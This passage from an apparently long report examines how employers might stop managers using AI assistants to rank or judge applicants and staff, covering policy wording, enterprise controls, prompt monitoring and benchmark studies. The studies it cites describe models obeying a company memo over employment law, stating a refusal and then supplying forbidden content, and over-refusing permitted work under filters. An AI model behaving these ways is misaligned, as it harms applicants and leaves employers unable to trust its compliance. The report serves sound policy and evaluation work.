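In the first, from 2025, about eight in ten work-related messages belonged to two broad groups: obtaining or interpreting information, and making decisions or solving problems. "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" ranked among the top five activities across occupations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. That category would presumably include a request to pick four of twelve workers for redundancy as well as requests to choose a printer or fix a spreadsheet formula, so it doesn't show how often people use ChatGPT for personnel decisions. The writing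 category is also too broad to show this. About two-thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to change text that the user supplied, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Those requests would include both correcting the commas in an appraisal and making its criticism harsher.

The second study, OpenAI's *Work at the frontier*, compares the messages of users in eight occupation groups, including human resources, with the traditional tasks of their own occupations. OpenAI reports in *How AI is expanding what people do at work* that, excluding generic work, 69% of HR workers' messages concerned tasks from other occupations. The remaining 31% matched HR tasks. Those tasks include answering questions about holiday entitlement, and the excluded generic messages may well include requests to summarise a document, so the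 31% is not the share of HR workers' messages about personnel decisions.

The manager with the 40 CVs may not work in HR. If she runs a sales team, her shortlist is an HR task done by someone in sales, which is the kind of crossover OpenAI set out to measure. The 69% figure is for the reverse case, in which HR staff do other people's work.

Google has studied Gemini's logs differently, by measuring the share of an occupation's listed tasks that show AI activity above a certain threshold. The share for the median occupation was 21%. TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT* warns that the two companies' results are not directly comparable. Google's method could show that people use AI for a task such as evaluating staff, but not how AI affects the result.

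Even with a perfect classifier, the share of messages about personnel decisions would understate how commonly managers use assistants to make them. Suppose a manager sends an assistant 20 messages a week, or about 1,000 a year. If she fills two vacancies and appraises eight people that year, and asks the assistant for a verdict each time, those ten messages are 1% of her total. Even if every manager in the country did the same, personnel decisions would still look like a niche use.

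Logs also end with the assistant's answer and don't show how it was used, and 40 CV summaries will probably be classified as document work. Surveys can overcount or undercount, because broad questions include managers who only drafted a training plan and may still miss a manager who relied on CV summaries. Staff may also hide uses they know are forbidden. The University of Melbourne and KPMG promised anonymity but still thought their figures might be too low for that reason.

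An employer's network records can fill part of the gap by showing which staff connect to a public assistant from a work computer. They do not include use on a private phone with a mobile connection, and they show little about whether someone visited ChatGPT to draw up a redundancy list or for a purpose unrelated to personnel.

### Four ways to write the rule

Employers' policies seem to cover which tools staff may use, what information they may enter and what they may use the answers for, judging by Proskauer's advice to approve defined uses and the breaches that the Melbourne researchers asked about. A firm that wants to keep its assistant out of personnel decisions has to say so in a sentence or two that a hurried manager will understand. The table compares four possible wordings. Its last column covers rejection letters that the manager drafts after choosing without AI.

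| Rule | "Best five of 40" | Summary of each CV | Rejection letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI must not make personnel decisions | Arguably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Staff must not use AI in personnel decisions | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Unclear |
| Staff must not ask AI to score, rank or recommend people | Forbidden | Allowed, at least as she reads it | Allowed |
| Staff must not enter information about applicants or employees | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if they contain names |

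The first wording is the weakest despite sounding strict, because the manager can say that she made the decision herself. A rule that "a human must make the final decision" has the same flaw, and may even encourage her by implying that everything before the final step is permitted.

The second clearly covers the shortlist, but whether it covers summaries depends on when a decision begins. A lawyer would probably consider reading the applications part of deciding, while a manager may consider it preparation, so if the firm wants to forbid summaries, it should name them.

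The third restricts what managers may type, which makes it easier to follow, but it doesn't cover opinions the assistant gives without being asked. A manager who asks for a neutral summary and gets one ending with "lacks management experience" has broken no rule. The firm could also require staff to disregard such remarks, but that is hard to do after reading them.

The fourth wording is the easiest to check because it concerns what staff enter into the assistant rather than their purpose. It would cover the summaries as well as the shortlist. It would also stop an HR officer from using the assistant to tidy up a letter confirming someone's parental leave, and a manager from using it to draft a thank-you note to a named employee, though the firm bought the product for ordinary office work like this. Staff who find the rule absurd in those cases may stop taking it seriously for summaries and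 shortlists.

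## Technical enforcement inside the employer's systems

Software can search text for certain kinds of data about applicants or employees, but enforcing a rule against asking for scores, rankings or recommendations requires identifying the purpose of a request. Administrators of general assistants have many controls that detect data and very few that respond to purpose. The main exception is a block that Microsoft built into Copilot for Teams meetings.

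### Who gets access

An administrator first decides who may use the assistant and which features they get. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes how administrators do this by assigning roles to staff or groups of staff. A role can determine which models, features and connections to other software they can use. A firm could, for instance, let nobody reach its recruitment database through the assistant, or only a few people in HR.

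These settings distinguish between people but not between the tasks they do. The manager with the 40 CVs needs the assistant for letters and spreadsheets, and her account has the same permissions when she works on the vacancy. To keep the assistant out of personnel decisions this way, the firm would have to withhold it from everyone who hires, appraises or dismisses staff, which means nearly all its managers.

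Access settings are more useful against tools that staff build inside the assistant. ChatGPT users can create custom GPTs, which are versions of the assistant with their own standing instructions and files. Administrators can see a list of these GPTs and their owners, and can delete them. A recruiter's "CV screener" would appear in that list, but a single prompt would not. Finding such a tool has some legal value, because the tool can make the employer the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act.

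ChatGPT Enterprise can also show users the firm's AI policy in a pop-up window every 30 days and whenever the text changes. The window doesn't block anything, but it helps because many employees don't know whether their employer has a written policy.

### Which files the assistant can read

Copilot answers many questions from the firm's own emails, documents and chats, but Microsoft says it uses only what the person asking already has permission to open. A sales manager therefore can't use it to read a disciplinary file in a folder she can't open. The limit doesn't stop her from using it on the 40 CVs, because she is filling the vacancy and needs access to them.

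A firm can go further with sensitivity labels, tags such as "Confidential" or "Personal" that it attaches to files and emails. Microsoft lets administrators exclude items with a chosen label from Copilot's answers. Copilot may still list such a file among its sources, but it does not read the contents. Administrators can also restrict whole sites, such as the HR department's. *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025), an article on the administrators' blog Office 365 for IT Pros, recommends this option for broad protection.

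If a firm labelled every application and appraisal and excluded files with that label from Copilot, the assistant could not rank or summarise them. Few other controls cover summaries. The firm would also lose harmless uses, such as correcting the wording of an appraisal that a manager has finished. CVs arrive without the label, so someone has to add it, or set up software that does, before the exclusion covers them.

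The exclusion does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025. In February 2026, Microsoft announced that it would extend the rule to everywhere firms keep Office files, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026). The article also mentions a bug, since fixed, that let Copilot Chat reveal content the rule should have blocked.

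### Filters on sensitive data

Data-loss prevention software stops confidential information from going where it should not, such as into an email to an outsider. Microsoft now applies it to what staff type into Copilot. The company scheduled the worldwide release for late March to late April 2026, according to its customer notice *MC1181998* (2025).

Copilot scans each prompt for types of data that the administrator has selected. If it finds one, it doesn't answer or search the firm's files or the web, and it tells the user that it can't complete the request. Microsoft says administrators receive an alert naming the rule and the type of data.

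Microsoft's ready-made policy covers about 90 types of data, nearly all of them numbers that identify a person, company or account, such as passport, tax, bank account and credit card numbers. It starts in a simulation mode that only records matches, and Microsoft tells administrators to change the mode if they want the policy to block prompts.

A filter like this can stop an HR officer who includes an employee's national insurance number in a request for a routine payroll letter. It would not stop a manager who pastes in twelve appraisals and asks which four people to make redundant, unless the appraisals contain one of the listed numbers. The filter also checks only the text of the prompt, not uploaded files, and most applicants' CVs reach a manager as files.

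Firms can define their own data types. Microsoft's example is the code name of a secret merger, which works well because the name rarely appears elsewhere. A firm could add "candidate", "shortlist" and "redundancy" in the same way, but these words would also match text about shortlisting suppliers or redundancy in computer networks, and they would miss many ordinary requests to compare people.

### Microsoft's block on judging people in meetings

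Microsoft's own German works council, a body that represents employees, at first resisted Copilot because some of its answers could amount to evaluating individuals or drawing unsupported conclusions about them. Microsoft (2024) acknowledges that Copilot might, if asked, summarise and rank how employees had performed in a meeting. The company says that such an assessment fell outside the aims of its AI principles, and that its engineers worked with the councils on ways to address it in the product.

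In December 2024 Microsoft introduced a setting called the Copilot inference and evaluation policy. Until then, Copilot would use what participants said in a Teams meeting to assess how someone felt or how well they had contributed. The new setting let an administrator select a group of users, and Copilot would decline their questions about anyone's performance, emotions or personal traits.

*Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings*, a post on the Office 365 for IT Pros blog, reports a test of such a block on a group of users. Copilot would not tell a user in the group whether a participant was happy or who had made the most positive contribution, but it answered the same question from a participant outside the group.

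The setting was off by default, and Microsoft describes it as applying only to Copilot in Teams meetings. Administrators had to turn it on through a programming interface, and the change could take a day. Because the setting restricted the people who asked the questions, a firm that wanted to protect one employee from them had to apply it to everyone who might attend a meeting with her.

Microsoft removed most of these weaknesses in March 2026. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (2026), which summarises a notice Microsoft sent to customers on 6 March, the company extended the block to all users as part of a move to a single Copilot across its products. This made the group setting unnecessary, and Microsoft scheduled its configuration interface for removal on 19 March. The company explained that its responsible AI principles call for blocking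 evaluations of workers' performance and judgements about people's emotions.

An employer therefore no longer has to find the setting or decide whom to include. The block also goes further than the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, which covers inferences from biometric data, because Copilot had drawn its conclusions from what people said.

This control comes closest, among those in these products, to filtering by purpose, because it depends on the kind of answer the user wants and not on the data in the question. But it doesn't detect why the user wants the answer, so Copilot gives the same refusal to a team leader who wants to thank the most helpful person in the meeting as to one who is preparing an appraisal. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that the original setting also stopped people from asking whether a colleague was participating in a meeting. On the other hand, a record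 of which points each person raised contains no judgement, though a manager may well base one on it.

The reported change concerns meetings, so it doesn't cover job applications. Microsoft's stated principle seems to cover appraisals of workers anywhere in Copilot, but it doesn't mention applicants, and it is unclear whether the company enforces it in ordinary chats. In its general description of Copilot in Teams, Microsoft says only that Copilot will not respond if it detects a breach of the company's responsible AI guidelines. It doesn't explain how Copilot detects breaches or how often it misses them.

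### Purpose rules in Claude and ChatGPT

Claude's nearest equivalent is a text box for organization-wide instructions. According to Anthropic's *Set organization instructions*, the owners of a firm's account can write up to 3,000 characters of instructions, which accompany every conversation and take precedence over a user's own. One of Anthropic's examples tells Claude to send staff who ask about HR policies to an email address instead of advising them. A firm could similarly write "Do not score, rank or recommend job applicants or employees", and could also prohibit summaries of CVs.

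An instruction like this can state the forbidden purpose in ordinary language, which a data filter cannot do. But this is model-level refusal, since the model has to interpret and apply the rule, and how reliably models do so has to be tested. Anthropic advises owners to test their instructions and warns that Claude's behaviour may vary in the rare cases where instructions directly contradict each other. It also says the instructions apply only in its products that support them.

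Only the owners can read the instructions, so a manager who hasn't seen the firm's written policy may first encounter the rule when Claude declines her request, and she may mistake the refusal for a fault in the product.

ChatGPT Enterprise appears to have no equivalent. OpenAI's guide to its settings covers models, memory, sharing, apps and custom GPTs, but lists no filter on the topic or purpose of a prompt. OpenAI's set-up guide mentions "Workspace Instructions" among the ways an organisation can tell employees how it expects them to use ChatGPT, so these seem to be guidance for staff rather than commands to the model.

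In a post on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT Business*, a customer on a different plan asked for the feature, wanting instructions that administrators control and that apply to every ordinary chat, as Claude's do. The customer pointed out that users manage their own custom instructions, and that a shared GPT's instructions apply only when someone chooses that GPT.

Microsoft Copilot already blocks harmful content in prompts and answers, but administrators can choose a group, such as investigators or social workers, whose members may turn this protection off for a conversation. A filter on personnel judgements could work in the same way, with the block on for everyone except HR staff whose use the firm has approved. It would be harder to build well, because graphic violence is usually recognisable from the text itself, whereas "compare these and give me the best five" may refer to applicants or to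 office chairs, depending on the attachments.

### Logs and later review

A firm that can't block a use may still be able to detect it. Microsoft sells a review tool, communication compliance, that checks Copilot conversations for keywords and certain types of data. It also uses classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to sort text into categories. According to Microsoft, when a prompt or an answer matches, it goes into a queue, where a reviewer can read the whole text.

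The classifiers that Microsoft suggests for this purpose detect threats, discrimination, corporate sabotage and breaches of regulations. A neutral request for the best five applicants fits none of these categories well, so a firm would probably need its own classifier. Because the tool checks answers as well as prompts, that classifier might also detect a summary that ends with "lacks management experience", though usually after the manager has read it.

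Employers using ChatGPT Enterprise can send its compliance logs to other companies' software for analysis, and what they detect depends on that software. OpenAI lists 13 such integrations, built by companies that specialise in data-loss prevention or in searching records for legal cases.

Usage dashboards are much less informative. The Copilot dashboard sorts prompts into four categories, "Ask and find", "Catch up", "Draft and brainstorm" and "Other", according to Microsoft's *MC1092459* (2025). OpenAI classifies ChatGPT conversations into broad task categories and shows administrators only the totals. A conversation used to shortlist applicants would be counted only as part of one of these categories.

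Full logs have another use, even where nobody reviews them routinely. A firm can look up what the manager asked and what the assistant answered when it has to give a rejected applicant the explanation that Colorado's new law requires. But it first has to suspect that the manager used the assistant for the decision, or else routinely check the conversations behind every vacancy.

### Why most alarms would be false

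Suppose the staff of a large firm type 200,000 prompts a week, and 1,000 of these ask for a judgement about an applicant or employee. The firm runs a detector that catches 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 199,000. It will raise 900 correct alarms and 3,980 false ones, so only about 18% of its alarms will be correct.

Permitted prompts outnumber forbidden ones 199 to 1, so with a 2% error rate on permitted prompts, most alarms are false. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alarm, the week's alarms take about 163 hours, roughly the work of four full-time employees. If the firm has the detector block prompts instead, it will refuse 3,980 permitted requests a week and still let 100 forbidden ones through.

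The table shows how the result changes if one thing about the example changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 3,980 | 18% |
| Detector catches 99% instead of 90% | 990 | 3,980 | 20% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.2% instead of 2% | 900 | 398 | 69% |
| Second check keeps 90% of correct alarms and removes 90% of false ones | 810 | 398 | 67% |
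| Firm checks only 1,500 prompts by managers who are filling vacancies, 300 of which seek a judgement | 270 | 24 | 92% |
| Only 100 of the 200,000 prompts seek a judgement | 90 | 3,998 | 2% |

The firm gains far more by reducing false alarms than by catching more of the forbidden prompts, which barely helps. With a given detector, though, reducing false alarms usually means flagging fewer prompts and so missing more of the forbidden ones. A second check avoids some of that trade-off if it uses information the first one lacked, such as attachments or earlier messages. If both checks rely on the same words, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the improvement will be smaller.

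The most practical approach is probably to review the prompts of managers who have a personnel decision to make. HR knows which managers have a vacancy, an appraisal round or a redundancy, and forbidden requests should be much more common among their prompts in those weeks. The firm would miss the other 700 requests in the example, but four reviewers would no longer spend their week reading other people's harmless prompts.

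The last row implies that if managers mostly obey a written policy, forbidden prompts become rarer and almost every alarm is false. Reviewers who find one real case in fifty alarms may start to dismiss them without reading them properly.

All these figures leave out managers who ask only for summaries. A detector that also had to catch those requests would probably make more errors.

### Monitoring the people who type

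In the first version of the example, reviewers would open nearly 4,000 harmless prompts every week. Staff use assistants for much the same things they discuss with a trusted colleague. In some prompts they will mention an illness, complain about a boss or ask about joining a union, and the employer would be reading these only because a program made a mistake.

According to Microsoft's *Configure a communication compliance policy to detect for Copilot interactions*, the review tool replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default, restricts access to people an administrator has chosen, and keeps a record for audits. Pseudonyms offer less protection for personnel prompts than for most others, because a request to fill a named vacancy in the Leeds sales team is almost enough to identify the manager who wrote it.

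In the EU, prompts linked to an employee are personal data, so the GDPR applies to the monitoring as well as to the manager's use of the CVs. The AI Act may apply too, since a classifier that checks every manager's prompts and reports breaches to HR arguably monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour, a high-risk use. An employer could then take on high-risk duties for the classifier while trying to avoid them for the assistant. A filter that only blocks passport numbers is much less likely to count as high-risk.

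Works councils have reasons to be wary of both the assistant and the monitoring. Carsten Schleicher, who chairs Microsoft's works council in Germany, told the company that employers could use generative AI to control performance and behaviour. A searchable record of everything staff type would serve that purpose at least as well as a ranking of who spoke best in a meeting. Microsoft suggests that customers might consult their works council even about its dashboard with four broad categories.

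Microsoft's councils in Germany and France agreed to a "tolerance phase", in which the company could deploy Copilot under restrictions while they examined it. An employer could try something similar for monitoring by agreeing in advance which managers and periods the checks cover, who reads the alarms, how soon the firm deletes them, and whether it may use the results to discipline anyone. Checks that begin with HR's list of open vacancies are easier to defend in such talks than a scan of all prompts because they expose fewer people's messages, although the people they cover may feel singled out.

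### Accounts the employer does not run

These controls are part of the firm's own account with a provider. When the manager signs in with her work account, the provider applies the firm's roles, filters and instructions and adds the conversation to the firm's logs. If she uses a personal account, she is a separate customer with her own settings. ChatGPT lets people stay signed in to a work account and a personal one at the same time, with separate chats, files and memory for each. Microsoft also has separate documentation for the Copilot that people use with a personal email address and the one for organisations.

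Owners of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace can block this kind of account switching, and a firm can restrict which websites its own computers open. Neither measure gives the firm control over an employee's phone. Most employees who use AI at work use free public tools at least some of the time, so managers may be shortlisting applicants with those tools even if the firm's own assistant is well configured and its logs contain no violations.

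Strict controls could even increase the use of unrestricted outside assistants, if managers turn to them when the company assistant declines a request. Nobody seems to have measured how many managers do this. It would be worse for applicants than an unrestricted company assistant, because the firm would have no record of the conversation if an applicant asked how it had reached its decision.

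## Tests of whether models refuse or stay within an assigned purpose

An employer can write "Do not score, rank or recommend job applicants" into some assistants' standing instructions, but it still has to find out how often the model follows that rule. Researchers have tested models on many kinds of company rules, such as bans on medical advice or on mentioning competitors. No published test appears to cover a manager asking for a ranking of applicants when the employer has banned it. The closest evidence suggests that good recent models follow one simple rule most of the time, but do much worse when a rule has exceptions or forbids only part of a request.

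### Where the rule sits

A provider can train a model to refuse certain kinds of requests. It shows the model many such requests with the refusals it wants, and adjusts the model until refusing becomes the likely response. Every customer then gets the same refusal, and an employer can't edit it.

An employer can rewrite its standing instruction to a model in a minute, because the instruction does not change the model itself. Providers train their models to give such instructions priority over the user's message, but what a model does depends on how it interprets the two together.

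A classifier works outside the model and checks the prompt, the answer or both. Older classifiers have fixed categories such as violence, while newer ones take the customer's own rule as input each time they run. *AdaGuard* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which interprets a developer's policies without retraining. A firm could write a rule against assessing applicants, and the classifier would check whether a manager's prompt breaks it. The product would then block the prompt or pass it to the assistant.

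### Refusals learned in training

Providers have little reason to train their assistants to refuse personnel requests, since their terms mostly allow hiring decisions with human review. The available tests suggest that models help with these requests. *You Are Rejected!* (2025) gave nine models the role of HR manager and a candidate's completed questionnaire. The models listed strengths and weaknesses and made a hiring recommendation, but rated no candidate "Not Recommended". The study assessed the quality of the recommendations, so it is only indirect evidence about refusal.

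In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) came closer to testing restraint in hiring by asking 18 models to choose 25 interview questions from a bank of 200. Fifty questions in the bank were unlawful under US federal rules, such as "Do you have a heart condition?" When the models had information only about the job, at most 6.6% of any model's choices were unlawful.

The researchers then added a company memo that gave a reason for asking about personal matters. When the memo presented this as internal policy, Gemini 2.5 Pro, running without its reasoning mode, chose unlawful questions 63.4% of the time, up from zero. Human HR professionals went from 1.2% to 11.6%, and nine of the 18 models did worse than the professionals. Newer models were often much less affected than older ones from the same provider. With a memo about insurance requirements, for example, GPT-4o-mini chose unlawful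 questions 41.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 0.6%.

A reminder that named the relevant laws removed most of the violations. Across the four memos, it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average violation rate from 36.9% to 1.2%. Many of these models evidently could apply the law but gave more weight to what the company had written. That is bad for applicants at a firm with unlawful policies, but mildly encouraging for a firm that wants to write a ban. However, a model could follow the reminder by choosing different questions from the bank, whereas a ban on ranking requires it to withhold what the user asked for.

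An employer can't find out what a model will refuse by asking it. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) compared models' stated rules with their behaviour. Four models gave the same rule, never to give advice on poisoning animals, but their consistency scores on it ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, where 0 means that every answer broke the rule. If models differ this much on a plainly harmful request, an assistant's statement that it never ranks applicants is weak evidence that it will refuse to.

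*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark for trained refusals, drew 314 risk categories from eight government frameworks and 16 policies of nine AI companies. These categories include automated decisions about employment. Responses in a category like this are hard to score from the prompt alone, because a request to rank candidates doesn't show whether a person will review the result. Treating every refusal as correct would penalise a model for helping a recruiter who meets all the conditions.

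### Models with a narrow role

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep to the job their instructions assign. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and an HR helper. They asked each one questions within its role and 3,351 unrelated exam questions on subjects such as virology and astronomy. They also reworded the exam questions to look relevant to the role. The table shows results in English for six of the 26 models.

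| Model | Accepts questions within its role | Declines plain exam questions | Declines reworded exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Lei and colleagues combine these rates in one score, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two refusal rates. GPT-5 has an average refusal rate of 80.9% and an acceptance rate of 99.05%, which gives a score of 89.0%. The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two figures, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. GPT-4o mini refused nearly all the exam questions but also refused a third of the questions it was supposed to answer.

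The length of the instructions made a large difference for some models. Qwen-3 (30B) declined about 30% of the plain exam questions when given only the first paragraph of the instructions, and 82% when given all eight. A firm that adds only one sentence about job applicants may therefore get weaker results than one that also describes what is allowed, gives examples and supplies a standard reply.

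Repeating the rule can also help, but it can make a model refuse questions it should answer. When Lei and colleagues added a reminder of the instructions after each user message, Llama-3.3's score rose from 53.9% to 95.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 79.9% to 71.4%, because it accepted only 57% of the questions within its role.

Answering one question outside the assigned purpose also made a model more likely to answer the next. As an HR helper, Llama-3.3 declined 99.6% of the plain exam questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53% right after answering a reworded one.

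An employer's task is in some ways harder than this, because ranking CVs closely resembles the office work the firm bought the assistant to do, whereas a virology question looks nothing like HR work. The firm also wants the assistant to do everything except a few tasks, and a model may recognise that boundary less reliably than the edge of a narrow role.

### Models with a list of forbidden topics

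Two other groups tested something closer to an employer's ban. In *Compass*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) invented eight organisations, each with written lists of what its chatbot should and should not do. One was a recruiting service for job seekers. Its chatbot was allowed to match people to jobs by skill, but not to filter them by age or sex, promise them a job or assess their personality.

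The models answered almost all the plainly permitted requests but refused few of the plainly forbidden ones. GPT-5 correctly refused one of the 80 forbidden requests to the recruiting service, and the best of the seven models refused 19. Across all eight organisations, correct refusals ranged from 13% to 40%. Telling the models more firmly to refuse barely changed this.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Choi and colleagues counted an answer to a forbidden request as correct only if the model explicitly refused. But the instructions they reproduce for a fictional car maker's chatbot require it to "politely redirect" prohibited topics, so a model that did this without explicitly refusing may have been marked wrong. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

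Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, used a better scoring method and newer models. They invented 30 companies with 882 rules between them, and listed what a correct answer to each request had to include and avoid. The five models tested on requests involving only one rule made errors in 2.4% to 4.2% of cases. The model that judged the answers missed about 30% of the errors that people found in a sample of harder cases. If it missed the same share here, the true error rates would be roughly 3% to 6%.

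Requests that involved several rules produced far more errors: 15.9% for GPT-5.5, 27.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, with an average of 33.1% across nine models. Usually the model followed one rule and neglected another. A manager could easily write such a request, for example by asking for a summary of her interview notes, an opinion on which candidate was strongest and a draft of the offer letter. Under a ban on recommendations, the assistant should write the letter but not say who was strongest.

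Liu and colleagues built their requests to expose this kind of failure, so the average of 33.1% doesn't predict what would happen in an office. Simpler ways of writing the requests produced errors in only 4% to 11% of cases. But mixed requests are common. Of 1,000 cases from chatbots that companies had deployed, 47.6% involved more than one policy.

*Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested models on 300 custom policies from 30 business fields under deliberate pressure, and found that they followed the policies substantially less well over several turns. A manager may spend an hour with the assistant on harmless parts of filling a vacancy, from the advertisement to the interview questions, before making a forbidden request.

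### Classifiers that apply a written rule

A separate classifier can enforce a ban far more strictly than the assistant does. Choi and colleagues put a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, in front of each chatbot and gave it the organisation's rules. With GPT-5 as the chatbot, this raised the rate of correct handling from 13% to 97% for plainly forbidden requests, but lowered it from 97% to 37% for permitted requests that resembled forbidden ones.

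Even on plainly permitted requests, the success rate fell from 99.8% to 94.7%. At the large firm in the earlier example, a filter with similar error rates would wrongly block almost 10,000 prompts a week, and only about 9% of its blocks would be correct.

*Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested whether six open models could apply a company's policies to requests from its own staff. It used nine policies, mostly on data security, and 225 requests, with many permitted requests written to share words or meaning with the policies. A model had to recognise a permitted request as permitted, or name the policy that a forbidden one broke. The best model did this correctly for 55% of the requests, and wrongly flagged nearly half of the permitted ones. A filter for personnel decisions could similarly wrongly flag a request for the best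 five bids from suppliers.

Classifiers built for custom rules have improved. *DynaGuard* (2025) introduced a collection of 40,000 custom policies with simulated conversations. The older LlamaGuard3 had an F1 score of 13.1% on this collection. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct and the share of violations it catches. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) report an F1 of 77.9% and an accuracy of 84.5% for a small, fast classifier, although on different tests.

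Rules with exceptions remain difficult for models. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations and asked which of a policy's rules each conversation broke. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest used invented concepts in its rules. The table shows the share of cases in which a model identified every broken rule and no others.

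| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B), whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B), one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This is a strict standard, because a typical conversation broke five or six rules and one mistake counted as failure. An employer with a single ban needs much less, but employers rarely keep a ban that simple for long. Once a firm allows summaries without opinions, or exempts HR staff for approved vacancies, its policy looks more like the second column. At that level of complexity, a common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, without checking the rest of the conversation. The results for gpt-oss-safeguard suggest that a firm should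 have its classifier check one rule at a time, with its exceptions, even though this costs more.

### A test with CVs

A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could write several sets of fictional CVs and give a model four requests about them and about a comparable purchasing task, with and without an employer's rule. Suppose the rule is "Do not score, rank, recommend or summarise job applicants". The table shows the correct response to each request.

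| Request | No employer rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Name the best five of these 40 applicants | Help | Decline |
| Summarise each CV | Help | Decline |
| Draft a rejection letter for an applicant the manager has already turned down | Help | Help |
| Name the best five of these 40 bids for the cleaning contract | Help | Help |

Helping where the table has "Decline" is wrongful compliance, and declining where it has "Help" is wrongful refusal. Evaluators should report the two rates separately, since an employer may accept more of one than the other.

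The difference between the two columns is the rule's effect. Suppose a model ranks the applicants in 98 of 100 trials without the rule and in 6 of 100 with it. The rule has then reduced rankings of applicants by 92 percentage points. If the model also declines to rank the bids in 1 of 100 trials without the rule and in 15 of 100 with it, the rule has increased refusals of legitimate purchasing work by 14 percentage points.

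Scorers would have to read each answer to the end, because when commercial models failed on Choi and colleagues' disguised requests, they most often stated a refusal and then supplied the forbidden content. A second version of the rule could allow summaries but forbid opinions, and scorers would then count unrequested remarks such as "slightly underqualified". Researchers should also place some requests at the end of long conversations. They should run the test in the product that employers actually use, and repeat it whenever the product's model changes.

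The number of trials limits how low an error rate the test can establish. If a model makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. If the model produced no rankings in response to 300 forbidden requests, an employer could be fairly confident that it would comply with fewer than 1% of similar requests, but no number of trials could show that it would never comply.

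### Why refusal suits personnel decisions poorly

Even if a model passed this test, providers would have a reason not to train a general refusal. Ranking applicants is lawful if an employer meets the applicable conditions, such as informing candidates and having a competent person review the result. A trained refusal would block employers who meet these conditions as well as managers who ignore them, and would also affect companies that build recruitment tools on the same model. Microsoft accepted a similar drawback when it blocked Copilot from judging people in Teams meetings, but that block covers only one feature of one product.

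The model also lacks the facts that separate proper use from misuse, as does a provider reading the chat. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examined this problem in five models with access to a company's internal tools. The tools returned ordinary business data but left out facts that determined whether an action broke company policy, such as the intended audience. A filter that reads only the visible text can't recover such facts. Similarly, the chat doesn't show whether the manager will read the other 35 CVs.

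The forbidden task may also be spread across several requests. A manager might ask a model to put each applicant's qualifications in a table one day and to help sort the table the next, without meaning to avoid a rule. Each step is ordinary clerical work, but together they can determine whom she interviews. A model that refused every such step would be useless for much of HR's routine work.

### Asking, warning and redirecting

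Besides complying or refusing, a model could ask whether a qualified person will read all the CVs, warn the manager that her firm restricts this use, or send her to an approved process. Anthropic's example of an organisation-wide instruction similarly sends questions about HR policy to an email address. This approach suits the many employees who don't know their employer's rules, because a manager who learns of the rule when she asks the model for help can still follow it.

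Models can stay within an assigned purpose, but not dependably. Liu and colleagues included requests where the chatbot had to check a condition before answering, and others where it had to send the user to a different channel. Error rates for checking a condition ranged from 17.9% for GPT-5.5 to 57.0% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, and seven of the nine models did worst on this type of request. Models often gave the restricted answer before the condition was met. Error rates for redirecting users ranged from 17.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 53.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

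The employer's systems could supply some of the missing context. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four models that evaluate job applicants, giving them information about which users had authority to change a decision and marking the requests. All four then complied with authorised users far more often than with others, and three did so every time. A firm could similarly let approved recruiters use the assistant to rank applicants and have it send other managers to HR.

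A model can't verify what a user will do with its answer, even if it can identify the user. A manager can promise to read every CV, but the model can't check whether she does. Asking her may still remind her of the duty, and the firm's log will contain her reply if a rejected applicant later asks how the firm decided. None of these studies measured whether managers act differently after such a question or warning. That would take an experiment with people who have a vacancy to fill, comparing how many CVs they open with and without the question.

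## Experiments on AI hiring advice and human review

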